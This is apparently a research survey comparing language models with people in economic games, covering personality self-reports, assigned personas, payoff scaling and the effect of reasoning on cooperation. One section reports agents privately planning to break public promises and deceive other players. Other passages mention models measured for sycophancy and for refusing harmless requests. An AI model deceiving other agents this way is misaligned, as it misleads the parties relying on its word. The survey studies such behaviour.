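| Accepting offers in the ultimatum game | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Thielmann and colleagues explain the pattern by what each situation allows. A dictator can exploit someone at no risk, so concern for others can affect the dictator's choice, whereas an ultimatum responder has nobody to exploit. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested this theory on 2,479 people and found mixed support, as concern for others predicted behaviour in only one of the two games where it should have.

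Agreeableness accounts for half of one percent of the variation in how people behave in social dilemmas, a figure obtained by squaring the correlation between the two. We should not expect a model's Big Five scores to explain much more of its behavior.

Han and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of 100 percent agreement with the human direction, but small groups of people would not reach 100 percent either. If the true correlation is 0.12, a sample of 27 people will show a positive correlation only about 72 percent of the time. If it is 0.07, the figure is 63 percent. This is only a rough guide, because Han and colleagues used other tasks and entered six traits at once. By this estimate, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are within the range that small human samples might produce, while the smaller models fall below it.

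*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a values questionnaire with their later choices in concrete scenarios, and found only a weak match in both groups.

People play in fairly stable ways, but the low correlations show that broad personality questions mostly fail to capture them. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's behaviour on two occasions in the same game correlated at 0.70 to 0.80, and their behaviour in different games at about 0.40. More specific questions predict play better. For example, the Zurich students' contribution tables correlated at about 0.4 with their live play.

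Imaginary money probably doesn't explain the models' results. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which personality predicted people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when they played for real money. But in the much larger collection of Thielmann and colleagues, the correlations for almost every trait were nearly the same with and without real stakes.

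### More specific questions and newer models

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, accepted that the Big Five had been a poor choice and ran a new test on 11 models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* added questions about attitudes and intentions towards one particular action, based on the theory of planned behaviour. For example, a model rates whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than how cautious it is in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

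When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the models nearly matched that. The average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. For social bias it was −0.59, so stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as expected, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show it more. Including social bias lowers the average to 0.25. Big Five scores again did not predict behavior. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

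The agreement mostly disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. Nine of the 11 models no longer had a correlation reliably above zero. Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama kept its correlation while Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times as large, lost it.

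For sycophancy, the questionnaire itself seems to have influenced the model's behaviour. Each questionnaire came in two opposing versions, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just rated. Self-reports were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation, with a correlation of 0.59, but sycophantic behaviour showed almost no correlation (−0.02). Honesty was more stable across conversations, and its link with self-reports weakened only from 0.67 to 0.53.

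Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 detailed personas. The personas made the models' self-reports more consistent across conversations in three quarters of cases, but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

The trouble may be that all these questionnaires were written for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He compared models with each other, which avoids correlating a model with its own random variation. He measured behaviour by having 151 people rate samples of the models' replies.

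The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. Wordiness was the only partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded. The models did differ in ways that observers could see, because the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges. The average of 0.09 is close to the correlation between agreeableness and behaviour in human games, but Contreras asked the models about the same behaviours that his raters judged, so the correlation should have been much higher.

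*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure for 25 models and four traits, even with scenarios designed to match the questionnaire statements closely.

### Personality in the prisoner's dilemma

Telling a model that it is agreeable changes how it plays social dilemmas. Sakai and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programs, with a list of personality scores in the prompt. They set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at the model's measured average. Agreeableness had the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other traits made little difference.

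The effects are strong partly because the assigned scores are extreme. A score of 1 for agreeableness lies 3.7 standard deviations below the human average, so almost nobody has it. But less extreme designs can also produce strong effects. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a simulated space and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Their assigned agreeableness correlated with their cooperation rate at 0.55, far more strongly than the 0.07 found for people in social dilemmas.

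That makes the null result for sycophancy seem partly due to the task. Agreeableness and cooperation are close in meaning, so a model that has just read a high agreeableness score can easily infer that it should cooperate. It is less obvious from the score whether the model should give up its view of a moral dilemma.

Sakai and colleagues also gave each model its own questionnaire scores. GPT-3.5-turbo played much the same with partners that cooperated or reciprocated, but it cooperated substantially more with programs that always defected or moved at random, and it earned slightly less as a result. GPT-4o also cooperated more with those programs. The scores worked more like instructions than descriptions of how the models already played, since repeating an accurate description should have changed little.

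Huang and Hadfi (2026), in *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, come closest to rebutting the view that self-reports are useless. They used adjectives to give agents personalities and had them play five two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Self-reported extraversion accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation in cooperation (a correlation of about 0.22). This is higher than the human figure for agreeableness, but extraversion is unrelated to people's prosocial behaviour in games. When other agents talked to the players and filled in the questionnaire about them, agreeableness was the best predictor, accounting for 8.7 percent of the variation. The measure of cooperation combines the prisoner's dilemma with two coordination games in which players have much less reason to defect, so it is unclear how much of this applies to social dilemmas.

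### Stated beliefs and play in the trust game

Researchers can also ask a model how a given kind of person would play, then check whether the model plays that way when assigned that character. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reported that GPT-4 agents behaved much like people in trust games. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Mannekote, Davies and colleagues tested whether three smaller open models played in line with their own stated beliefs.

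Mannekote and colleagues used 50 invented people, each with an age, education, political views and other attributes, plus randomly chosen Big Five scores. They first had the model predict how an attribute affects trust, for example by ranking age groups from most to least trusting. The model then played each person as the sender in a trust game with $10. The researchers compared the predicted ranking with the ranking by money sent. The table gives the median rank correlation over nine attributes, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

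| What the model had to predict | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general, with no mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust in general, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Giving the models the rules first did not help. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars gives better rankings than asking about trust, but in their figures this holds only for Gemma. The medians are also rough, because an attribute with two values, such as US citizenship, can only score 1 or −1, so a guess would get a perfect score half the time.

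The models also greatly overestimated how much personality matters. When they predicted dollar amounts, their estimates of the share of variation explained by openness were off by 54 to 56 percentage points, and errors with this method were generally overestimates. In people, the correlation between openness and prosocial behaviour in games is 0.07, so openness explains about half of one percent of the variation. The models' estimates resemble stereotypes of open-minded people more than the experimental results, and the models' own play didn't match those stereotypes.

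Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs into the prompt. Reminding a model of its own beliefs raised the match from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but Gemma's fell from 0.40 to about zero. Slightly altered beliefs worked badly in all three models, with matches of 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. This makes it hard for a researcher to simulate, for example, a population in which older people are more trusting if the model assumes the opposite.

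In a last experiment, the models forecast their own moves over up to six rounds against a partner that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5. Their errors mostly grew the further ahead they forecast, even though the partner's moves were known in advance. The exception was the smaller Llama when the partner returned $3 or $5. All three models answered without extended reasoning, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent.

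*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to social dilemmas. It uses models' stated preferences to predict what they will do in the final round, when planning ahead no longer matters. Every model earned more for itself in every game than its stated preferences implied, and the altruism inferred from its moves was close to zero. This did not always hurt the other players. In a game with a shared resource, overcrowding lowers everyone's returns, so a player can earn more by taking less, and some of the restraint that looks considerate is also the most profitable choice.

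## When the assigned role and the payoffs pull apart

An experiment can distinguish a considerate player from a greedy one only if the assigned character, the payoffs and the stated intention sometimes conflict. Three studies from 2026 create such conflicts.

### The same game with larger and smaller numbers

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards, so lower numbers were better. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor and changed nothing else in the prompt. They used ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and the table gives the penalties for three of them.

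| This player | The partner | Penalty at scale 0.01 | Penalty at scale 1 | Penalty at scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.02 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.06 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive factor λ should not change the choices of a player who minimises their own expected penalty. Suppose the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p. At λ = 1, the expected penalty is 6(1 − p) for defecting and 2p + 10(1 − p) for cooperating, so cooperating adds 4 − 2p to the expected penalty. At other scales the difference is λ(4 − 2p). This is positive for every possible p, so defecting is the better choice in a single round at any scale. Over ten rounds, the player compares the total penalties of whole strategies, which are all multiplied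 by λ too, so their ranking stays the same.

A generous player, who minimises the combined penalty of both players, also has no reason to play differently when the scale changes. At scale 1, the combined penalty is 4 if both cooperate, 10 if only one does and 12 if both defect, so this player prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. At scale 0.01 the totals are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.12, which leaves that preference unchanged.

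People may have a reason to change their behavior as the stakes grow. Suppose someone feels guilty about exploiting a cooperative partner, and the guilt weighs as much as 1 penalty point at every scale. Exploiting the partner saves 0.02 points at the smallest scale, which isn't worth the guilt, and 2,000 at the largest, which is. Huynh and colleagues note that in experiments with people, raising real stakes usually has a modest effect that tends to run in the same direction for a given game.

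The main results in the latest version of the study cover five models. Each agent played against another agent running on the same model. Each agent's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and did not reveal the partner's persona. These sentences state a disposition outright, unlike the role prompts that Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5. Each model played every combination of ten scales, five prompt languages and four persona pairings ten times, for a total of 10,000 games across the five models.

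The persona effect in the next table is the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative persona minus that of agents with the selfish one. It should be positive.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate across scales | Persona effect, scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 to 0.45 | −0.22 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 to 0.68 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
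| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 to 0.87 | −0.46 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.40 to 0.49 | −0.91 | −0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.27 to 0.91 | −0.44 | −0.30 |

The scale of the payoffs affected cooperation in all five models, but in different directions. Grok and GPT cooperated least at the smallest scale, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. An earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, reported that higher stakes made models more cooperative. The newer results do not support this as a general rule.

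At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more as a selfish persona than as a cooperative one. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as the cooperative persona, and GPT's persona effect was not clearly different from zero. Qwen and Grok cooperated more as the selfish persona at every scale. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated in 7 percent of decisions as the cooperative persona and 80 percent as the selfish one.

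A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did not show this reversal. It followed its persona at every scale, with effects of +0.58 and +0.68. Huynh and colleagues report it separately because its provider had labelled it a preview.

Averages over both personas can hide the reversal. Claude's overall cooperation rate was 0.38 at a scale of 0.1 and 0.37 at a scale of 0.25. The agents were split evenly between the personas, so the published figures imply that cooperation rose from about 0.26 to 0.47 among the cooperative agents and fell from about 0.50 to 0.27 among the selfish ones.

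### Why small numbers might reverse a persona

Huynh and colleagues offer several explanations and say that their design can't separate them. One is that the persona sentence may have more influence at small scales, because it stays the same while the numbers shrink. The persona effect was larger there in all five models, though only barely in Claude. But if the sentence had more influence, a cooperative character should have cooperated more at small scales, and it cooperated less.

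Models might also process decimals differently from whole numbers. In a small check with Gemini 3.5, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed the cooperation rate by about 0.01, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 0.10, so the number of decimal places alone explains little. The order of the options can't explain the reversal, since Option A meant defection at every scale.

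The researchers suspect that the story in the prompt explains how Qwen and Grok behaved. A prisoner can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogators, and a model that interpreted cooperation as helping the interrogators would treat betraying the partner as the cooperative choice.

Some models may read the penalties as rewards, a possibility not on their list. The same numbers would then form a prisoner's dilemma with the options swapped. The option meant as cooperation would give a player more whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would get more if both chose the option meant as defection (6 each instead of 2). A selfish player who made this mistake would "cooperate" and a cooperative one would "defect", as in the data.

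The Arabic and Chinese prompts make the misreading easy, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. However, that wording was the same at every scale, so it could explain the change in Claude and Gemini only if small numbers made the misreading more likely. A simple test would be to compare the persona effects in those two languages with those in the other three.

The wording also complicates comparisons between languages, where cooperation rates often differed widely. At scale 1, Claude cooperated in 26 percent of decisions in Vietnamese and 69 percent in Chinese. Grok, playing in English, cooperated in 14 percent of decisions at the smallest scale and nearly all of them at the largest. The language with the most cooperation differed from model to model, so the results don't suggest that any one language makes models cooperative.

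Huynh and colleagues also measured whether an agent's next move depended more on its own last move or on its partner's. Its own last move mattered more in every model, narrowly for Claude (0.29 against 0.24, where 0 means no influence) and by a wide margin for Qwen (0.75 against −0.10). These figures pool both personas, which may be why they look unlike the conditional cooperation of the Zurich students. If some agents always cooperated and the rest always defected, an agent's own last move would also predict its next move very well, and Qwen's two personas came close to this.

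### Roles on or off, payoffs shown or hidden

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) varied whether players had a role and whether they could see the payoffs. The game has four players. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or doesn't, and a citizen buys cheap or green products. One model made all four choices in separate prompts, and no player saw what the others chose.

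The main measure was how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an example. The researchers wrote 53 scenarios of two kinds:

- In 41 Green-dominant scenarios, the four environmentally friendly choices together form an equilibrium and the four harmful ones do not. One scenario has a carbon tax so high that polluting is unprofitable.
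- In 12 Tragedy-dominant scenarios, the harmful choices form an equilibrium and the friendly ones do not. In one, a trade embargo has cut off the parts needed for clean production.

Despite their name, the Tragedy-dominant games are not necessarily social dilemmas. In one about a debt crisis, the industrialist is better off when everyone makes the harmful choice, earning 15, than when everyone makes the friendly one, earning 3.

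Players with roles read a short description of their motives. Some players got a payoff table covering all 16 combinations of choices, and the others had to infer their incentives from the story. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran each scenario five times in each of the four conditions. The results table gives the percentage of runs that reached equilibrium in the Green-dominant scenarios.

| Model | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
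|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |

In the Tragedy-dominant scenarios, only the Qwen models ever reached equilibrium. Without roles and with visible payoffs, Qwen-32B reached it in 90 percent of runs and Qwen-7B in 65 percent. Qwen-7B also reached it in 6.7 percent of runs in each of the two conditions with hidden payoffs. All other rates were zero. Llama therefore hardly reacted to the changes in roles and payoff visibility, while Mistral lost its coordination in the Green-dominant scenarios without improving in the Tragedy-dominant ones.

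Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs. The zeros for Qwen with roles and visible payoffs support this. The fall from 96.1 to 16.6 percent is not evidence for it, because that fall occurred when players without roles were shown the payoffs. A player who followed those payoffs would have kept making the friendly choice, because it was part of an equilibrium. When the payoffs were hidden, a model could score well by picking whatever sounded greener. Qwen-32B may have associated a payoff table with selfish play instead of working out the best choice. The group measure also exaggerates its errors, since four players who each choose correctly 64 percent of the time, independently of each other, reach equilibrium in only 17 percent of runs (0.64⁴).

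According to the paper's appendix, only the players without roles were told to reason about Nash equilibria. Some of the apparent effect of removing a role could come from that instruction.

Payoffs still influenced players who had roles. In the Tragedy-dominant scenarios, with payoffs hidden, all four Llama players made the friendly choice in 45 percent of runs and all four Mistral players did in 58 percent. With payoffs visible, neither group did so in any run. In one example from the paper, an industrialist played by Qwen-7B chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14. A group can miss the equilibrium even when some of its members respond to the payoffs.

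The paper also reports that when models had roles, more than 99 percent of the equilibria they reached were green. This adds little, because the harmful combination could be an equilibrium only in the Tragedy-dominant scenarios, where models with roles almost never reached equilibrium.

The players did not always act in character either. The industrialist's description includes the words "You prefer profitability and flexibility", along with a warning about scandals and regulation. In another example, Qwen-7B played this industrialist during an economic crisis that favoured polluting, and chose clean production for the sake of sustainability and corporate responsibility. That choice goes against the payoffs and fits the description poorly. The roles may have worked partly by making the model answer as a responsible public figure would.

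### Broken announcements, planned and unplanned

A move that doesn't fit a role can be a mistake or a deliberate choice, and the move alone doesn't show which. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recorded agents' intentions before they moved in *When Agents Lie* (ICML 2026). They had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no assigned characters.

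In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements one after another. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose an action, which did not have to match its own announcement.

One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. In an example from the prompts, one diner who orders the expensive meal earns 6.8 and leaves the other four with 1.8 each. An agent that announces it will order the cheap meal can then behave in four ways.

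| Private plan | Announcement | Action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | The agent kept an honest announcement |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | The agent broke its announcement as planned |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | The agent broke its announcement without having planned to |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | The agent planned to break its announcement but kept it |

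In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements and Llama broke 98.4 percent. Llama also broke 98.6 percent in a game about a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. In these most deceptive conditions, the model's private plan already included breaking the announcement in more than 90 percent of the cases where it did so.

None of the models was dishonest in every game. Claude broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. But it kept all its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort.

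GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements were planned. In this game, a player who honestly intends to volunteer can get a higher payoff by backing out after hearing that someone else will volunteer. GPT-5.2 also went from breaking 10 percent of its announcements in the first round to more than 30 percent by the fifth, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to free-ride on the others.

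An agent can break its announcement without being selfish. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99. The Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly, even though they misled each other about as often as the GPT-5.2 agents did.

Agents can also become more honest without cooperating more. When one Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive meals. The agents' ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they kept ordering expensive meals and earning 2.00.

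Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as non-binding. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in all-Llama groups ordered cheap meals after hearing everyone else announce expensive ones.

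The prompts made planned deception easy. They included an instruction to maximise the agent's own outcome, separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, and an assurance that the plan was private. The plan was repeated in the prompt before the final choice, which probably made agents more likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the move. The 90 percent figure therefore describes how often breaking an announcement matched an earlier written plan.

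### Failing at a role and breaking one's word

A persona sentence is an instruction from the experimenter, so a model that plays against it hasn't broken a promise. Playing the role well can conflict with being honest to the other players. For example, an agent with a selfish persona that announces cooperation, plans to defect and then defects has played its role well but misled everyone else. An agent with a cooperative persona fails at its role if it plans to cooperate and then defects, but it breaks its word only if it announced the plan.

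GPT-3.5's competitive characters cooperated in a third of their decisions, and Gemini cooperated more as a selfish persona than as a cooperative one. In either case, the model may have misunderstood the game, failed to connect the role with a move, or given the role little weight. The persona experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they recorded no plans before the moves. Manoranjan and Gaikwad did collect explanations, but their answer format put the action first, so the explanations can't serve as evidence of a prior plan. A statement of intention before each move at a scale of 0.1 could have shown whether Gemini's selfish persona meant to cooperate or had confused the two options.

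## Cooperation rates beside human rates, and the effect of reasoning

Without a persona, a model's cooperation rate doesn't depend on how well it plays a role, so researchers can compare that rate directly with people's. The rates they have found range from almost zero to 100 percent. Much of the variation comes from differences between models and between their partners, and some from whether the model reasons before it moves.

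### Early repeated games

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, and repeated each game 100 times. The partner was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models received only the last ten rounds of history, because Llama 2 behaved oddly when it received all of it. With the full history, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds against a program that always defected, then drifted back to full cooperation after round 50.

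Llama 2 almost never cooperated when its partner cooperated 40 percent of the time or less, but it switched to cooperation once the partner's rate passed 60 or 70 percent. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even with mostly hostile partners. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated nearly every time.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models are at least as cooperative as typical people, based on their strategies rather than their cooperation rates. With hostile partners, the models' moves best fitted grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner's first defection and then always defects. In earlier experiments, most people in unfavourable conditions defected from the start. These two strategies produce nearly the same moves here, since a grim-trigger player facing a partner that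 cooperates 30 percent of the time cooperates in an average of 1.4 rounds out of 100 (1/0.7). The people in the earlier experiments also played other people, while the models played a random program. Such a program never rewards cooperation, so defecting earns more in every round, and people who noticed this might defect more than usual.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-4 rather unforgiving in ten-round games. In each round, both players got 8 points if they cooperated and 5 if they defected, while a lone defector got 10 and left the other player with nothing. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated. But when a program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. This earned it 90 points, whereas going back to cooperation would have earned it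 72. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, and people respond to that information in the same way.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. The experiment had no group of people playing each other, so it doesn't provide a human rate for comparison.

### Small open models and recorded human play

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared the cooperation rates of five small open models with those of people who had played 100 rounds in a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. In the experiment, 92 people kept the same partner throughout, while another 96 changed partners from round to round. Players chose between yellow and blue, the cooperative option. Choosing blue lowered a player's own score by 1 point and raised the partner's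 by 3, whatever the partner chose.

People cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled. The drop makes sense because a new partner can't return a favour from the previous round.

The models didn't reproduce the human drop in cooperation when partners change. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B stayed above 87 percent in both. Gemma had the largest drop, from 93 to 88 percent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners were supposedly changing, with Phi Mini rising from 28 to 50 percent.

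The experiment has several weaknesses. Blue always meant cooperation and came first in the prompt, so Qwen's 100 percent cooperation could reflect only a preference for the first option. Gao and Raffo told one agent that its opponent would vary, but they paired it with an agent that had no memory instead of actually changing its partner. The results appear to come from a single 100-round game per model and condition. The prompt also told the model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which is close to assigning it a persona.

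Most of the models also earned more points than the people did, but this adds little to the cooperation rates, because these payoffs give the average player 100 points over the 100 rounds plus 2 for every percentage point of cooperation. That formula gives 212.2 and 157 points for the two human groups, exactly what they earned.

### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, labeling the options with neutral letters and randomizing their order. The models behaved much like one another in games that called for coordination or outguessing an opponent, but differed widely in games that called for cooperation.

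| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation rate | 0.015 | 0.715 | about 0.5 |

Affonso reports a 48-fold gap between the cooperation rates of the lowest model, GPT-5 Nano, and the highest, Claude Opus 4.6. That ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero, but the models also differ far more in cooperation than in the other measures by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). The paper does not give this coefficient for cooperation, but it can be calculated from the 25 published rates.

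The rates are pooled across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. The average over all 25 models is 39 percent, close to the 37 percent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The resemblance disappears when the models' play is broken down by round and by what the partner did. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. All figures in the next table are percentages.

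| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
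| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The first four models are strict conditional cooperators. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. Of the nine models with published round-by-round rates, the four larger Claude models are above that range and the other five are below it.

Affonso interprets Claude Opus's final-round cooperation as a sign that it treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, and Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection as exploiting the trust it had built up. Affonso concedes that Claude may simply not apply backward induction to these games.

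Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, but among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. Neither trend holds for the developers' other models. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 percent of decisions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7 percent, was well below Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, so knowing only that a model came from OpenAI would help little in predicting how much it cooperates.

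Some of the differences come from the partners. The nine largest models played only against fixed programs, while the other 16 also played each other, and some of those 16 defected almost constantly. A conditional cooperator cooperates less against such partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in about 72 percent of the rounds it could respond to, compared with only 50 percent for the partners of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

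The published response rates allow a rough correction for differences in partners' moves. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of partner moves and responded as it usually does, it would have cooperated in about 49 percent of rounds instead of 68. Haiku cooperated in 37 percent, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 31 points to 12. Giving Haiku the mix Opus met instead leaves a gap of 17 points. Both calculations probably overcorrect, because they ignore that a cooperative player also makes some partners more cooperative. Still, they weaken Affonso's suggestion that Claude models become much more cooperative as they become more capable.

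### Giving with and without reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four reasoning models with counterparts that answer more directly. Each model played each single-round game 100 times, with no stated goal.

In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who received double. In the public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. The table shows the average percentage of points given away in the dictator game and the percentage of cooperative choices in the other two, first without reasoning and then with it.

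| Models | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

All twelve cooperation rates fell with reasoning, but by very different amounts. The OpenAI and Google models went from nearly always cooperating to seldom doing so. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always cooperated even with reasoning.

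In the dictator game, reasoning brought the models closer to people, who give 28 percent on average. DeepSeek-R1 matched that average almost exactly, but its gifts barely varied, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its answers look more like those of one person asked 100 times than those of a group of people.

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning. Only the Claude pair is the same model with reasoning turned on or off. Claude changed least in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, apart from DeepSeek, which had little room to fall in the prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado therefore also varied reasoning within one model, GPT-4o, by prompting it to write out a set number of steps before choosing. Its contribution rate in the public goods game was 96 percent without the steps, fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps, and was 33 percent with fifteen.

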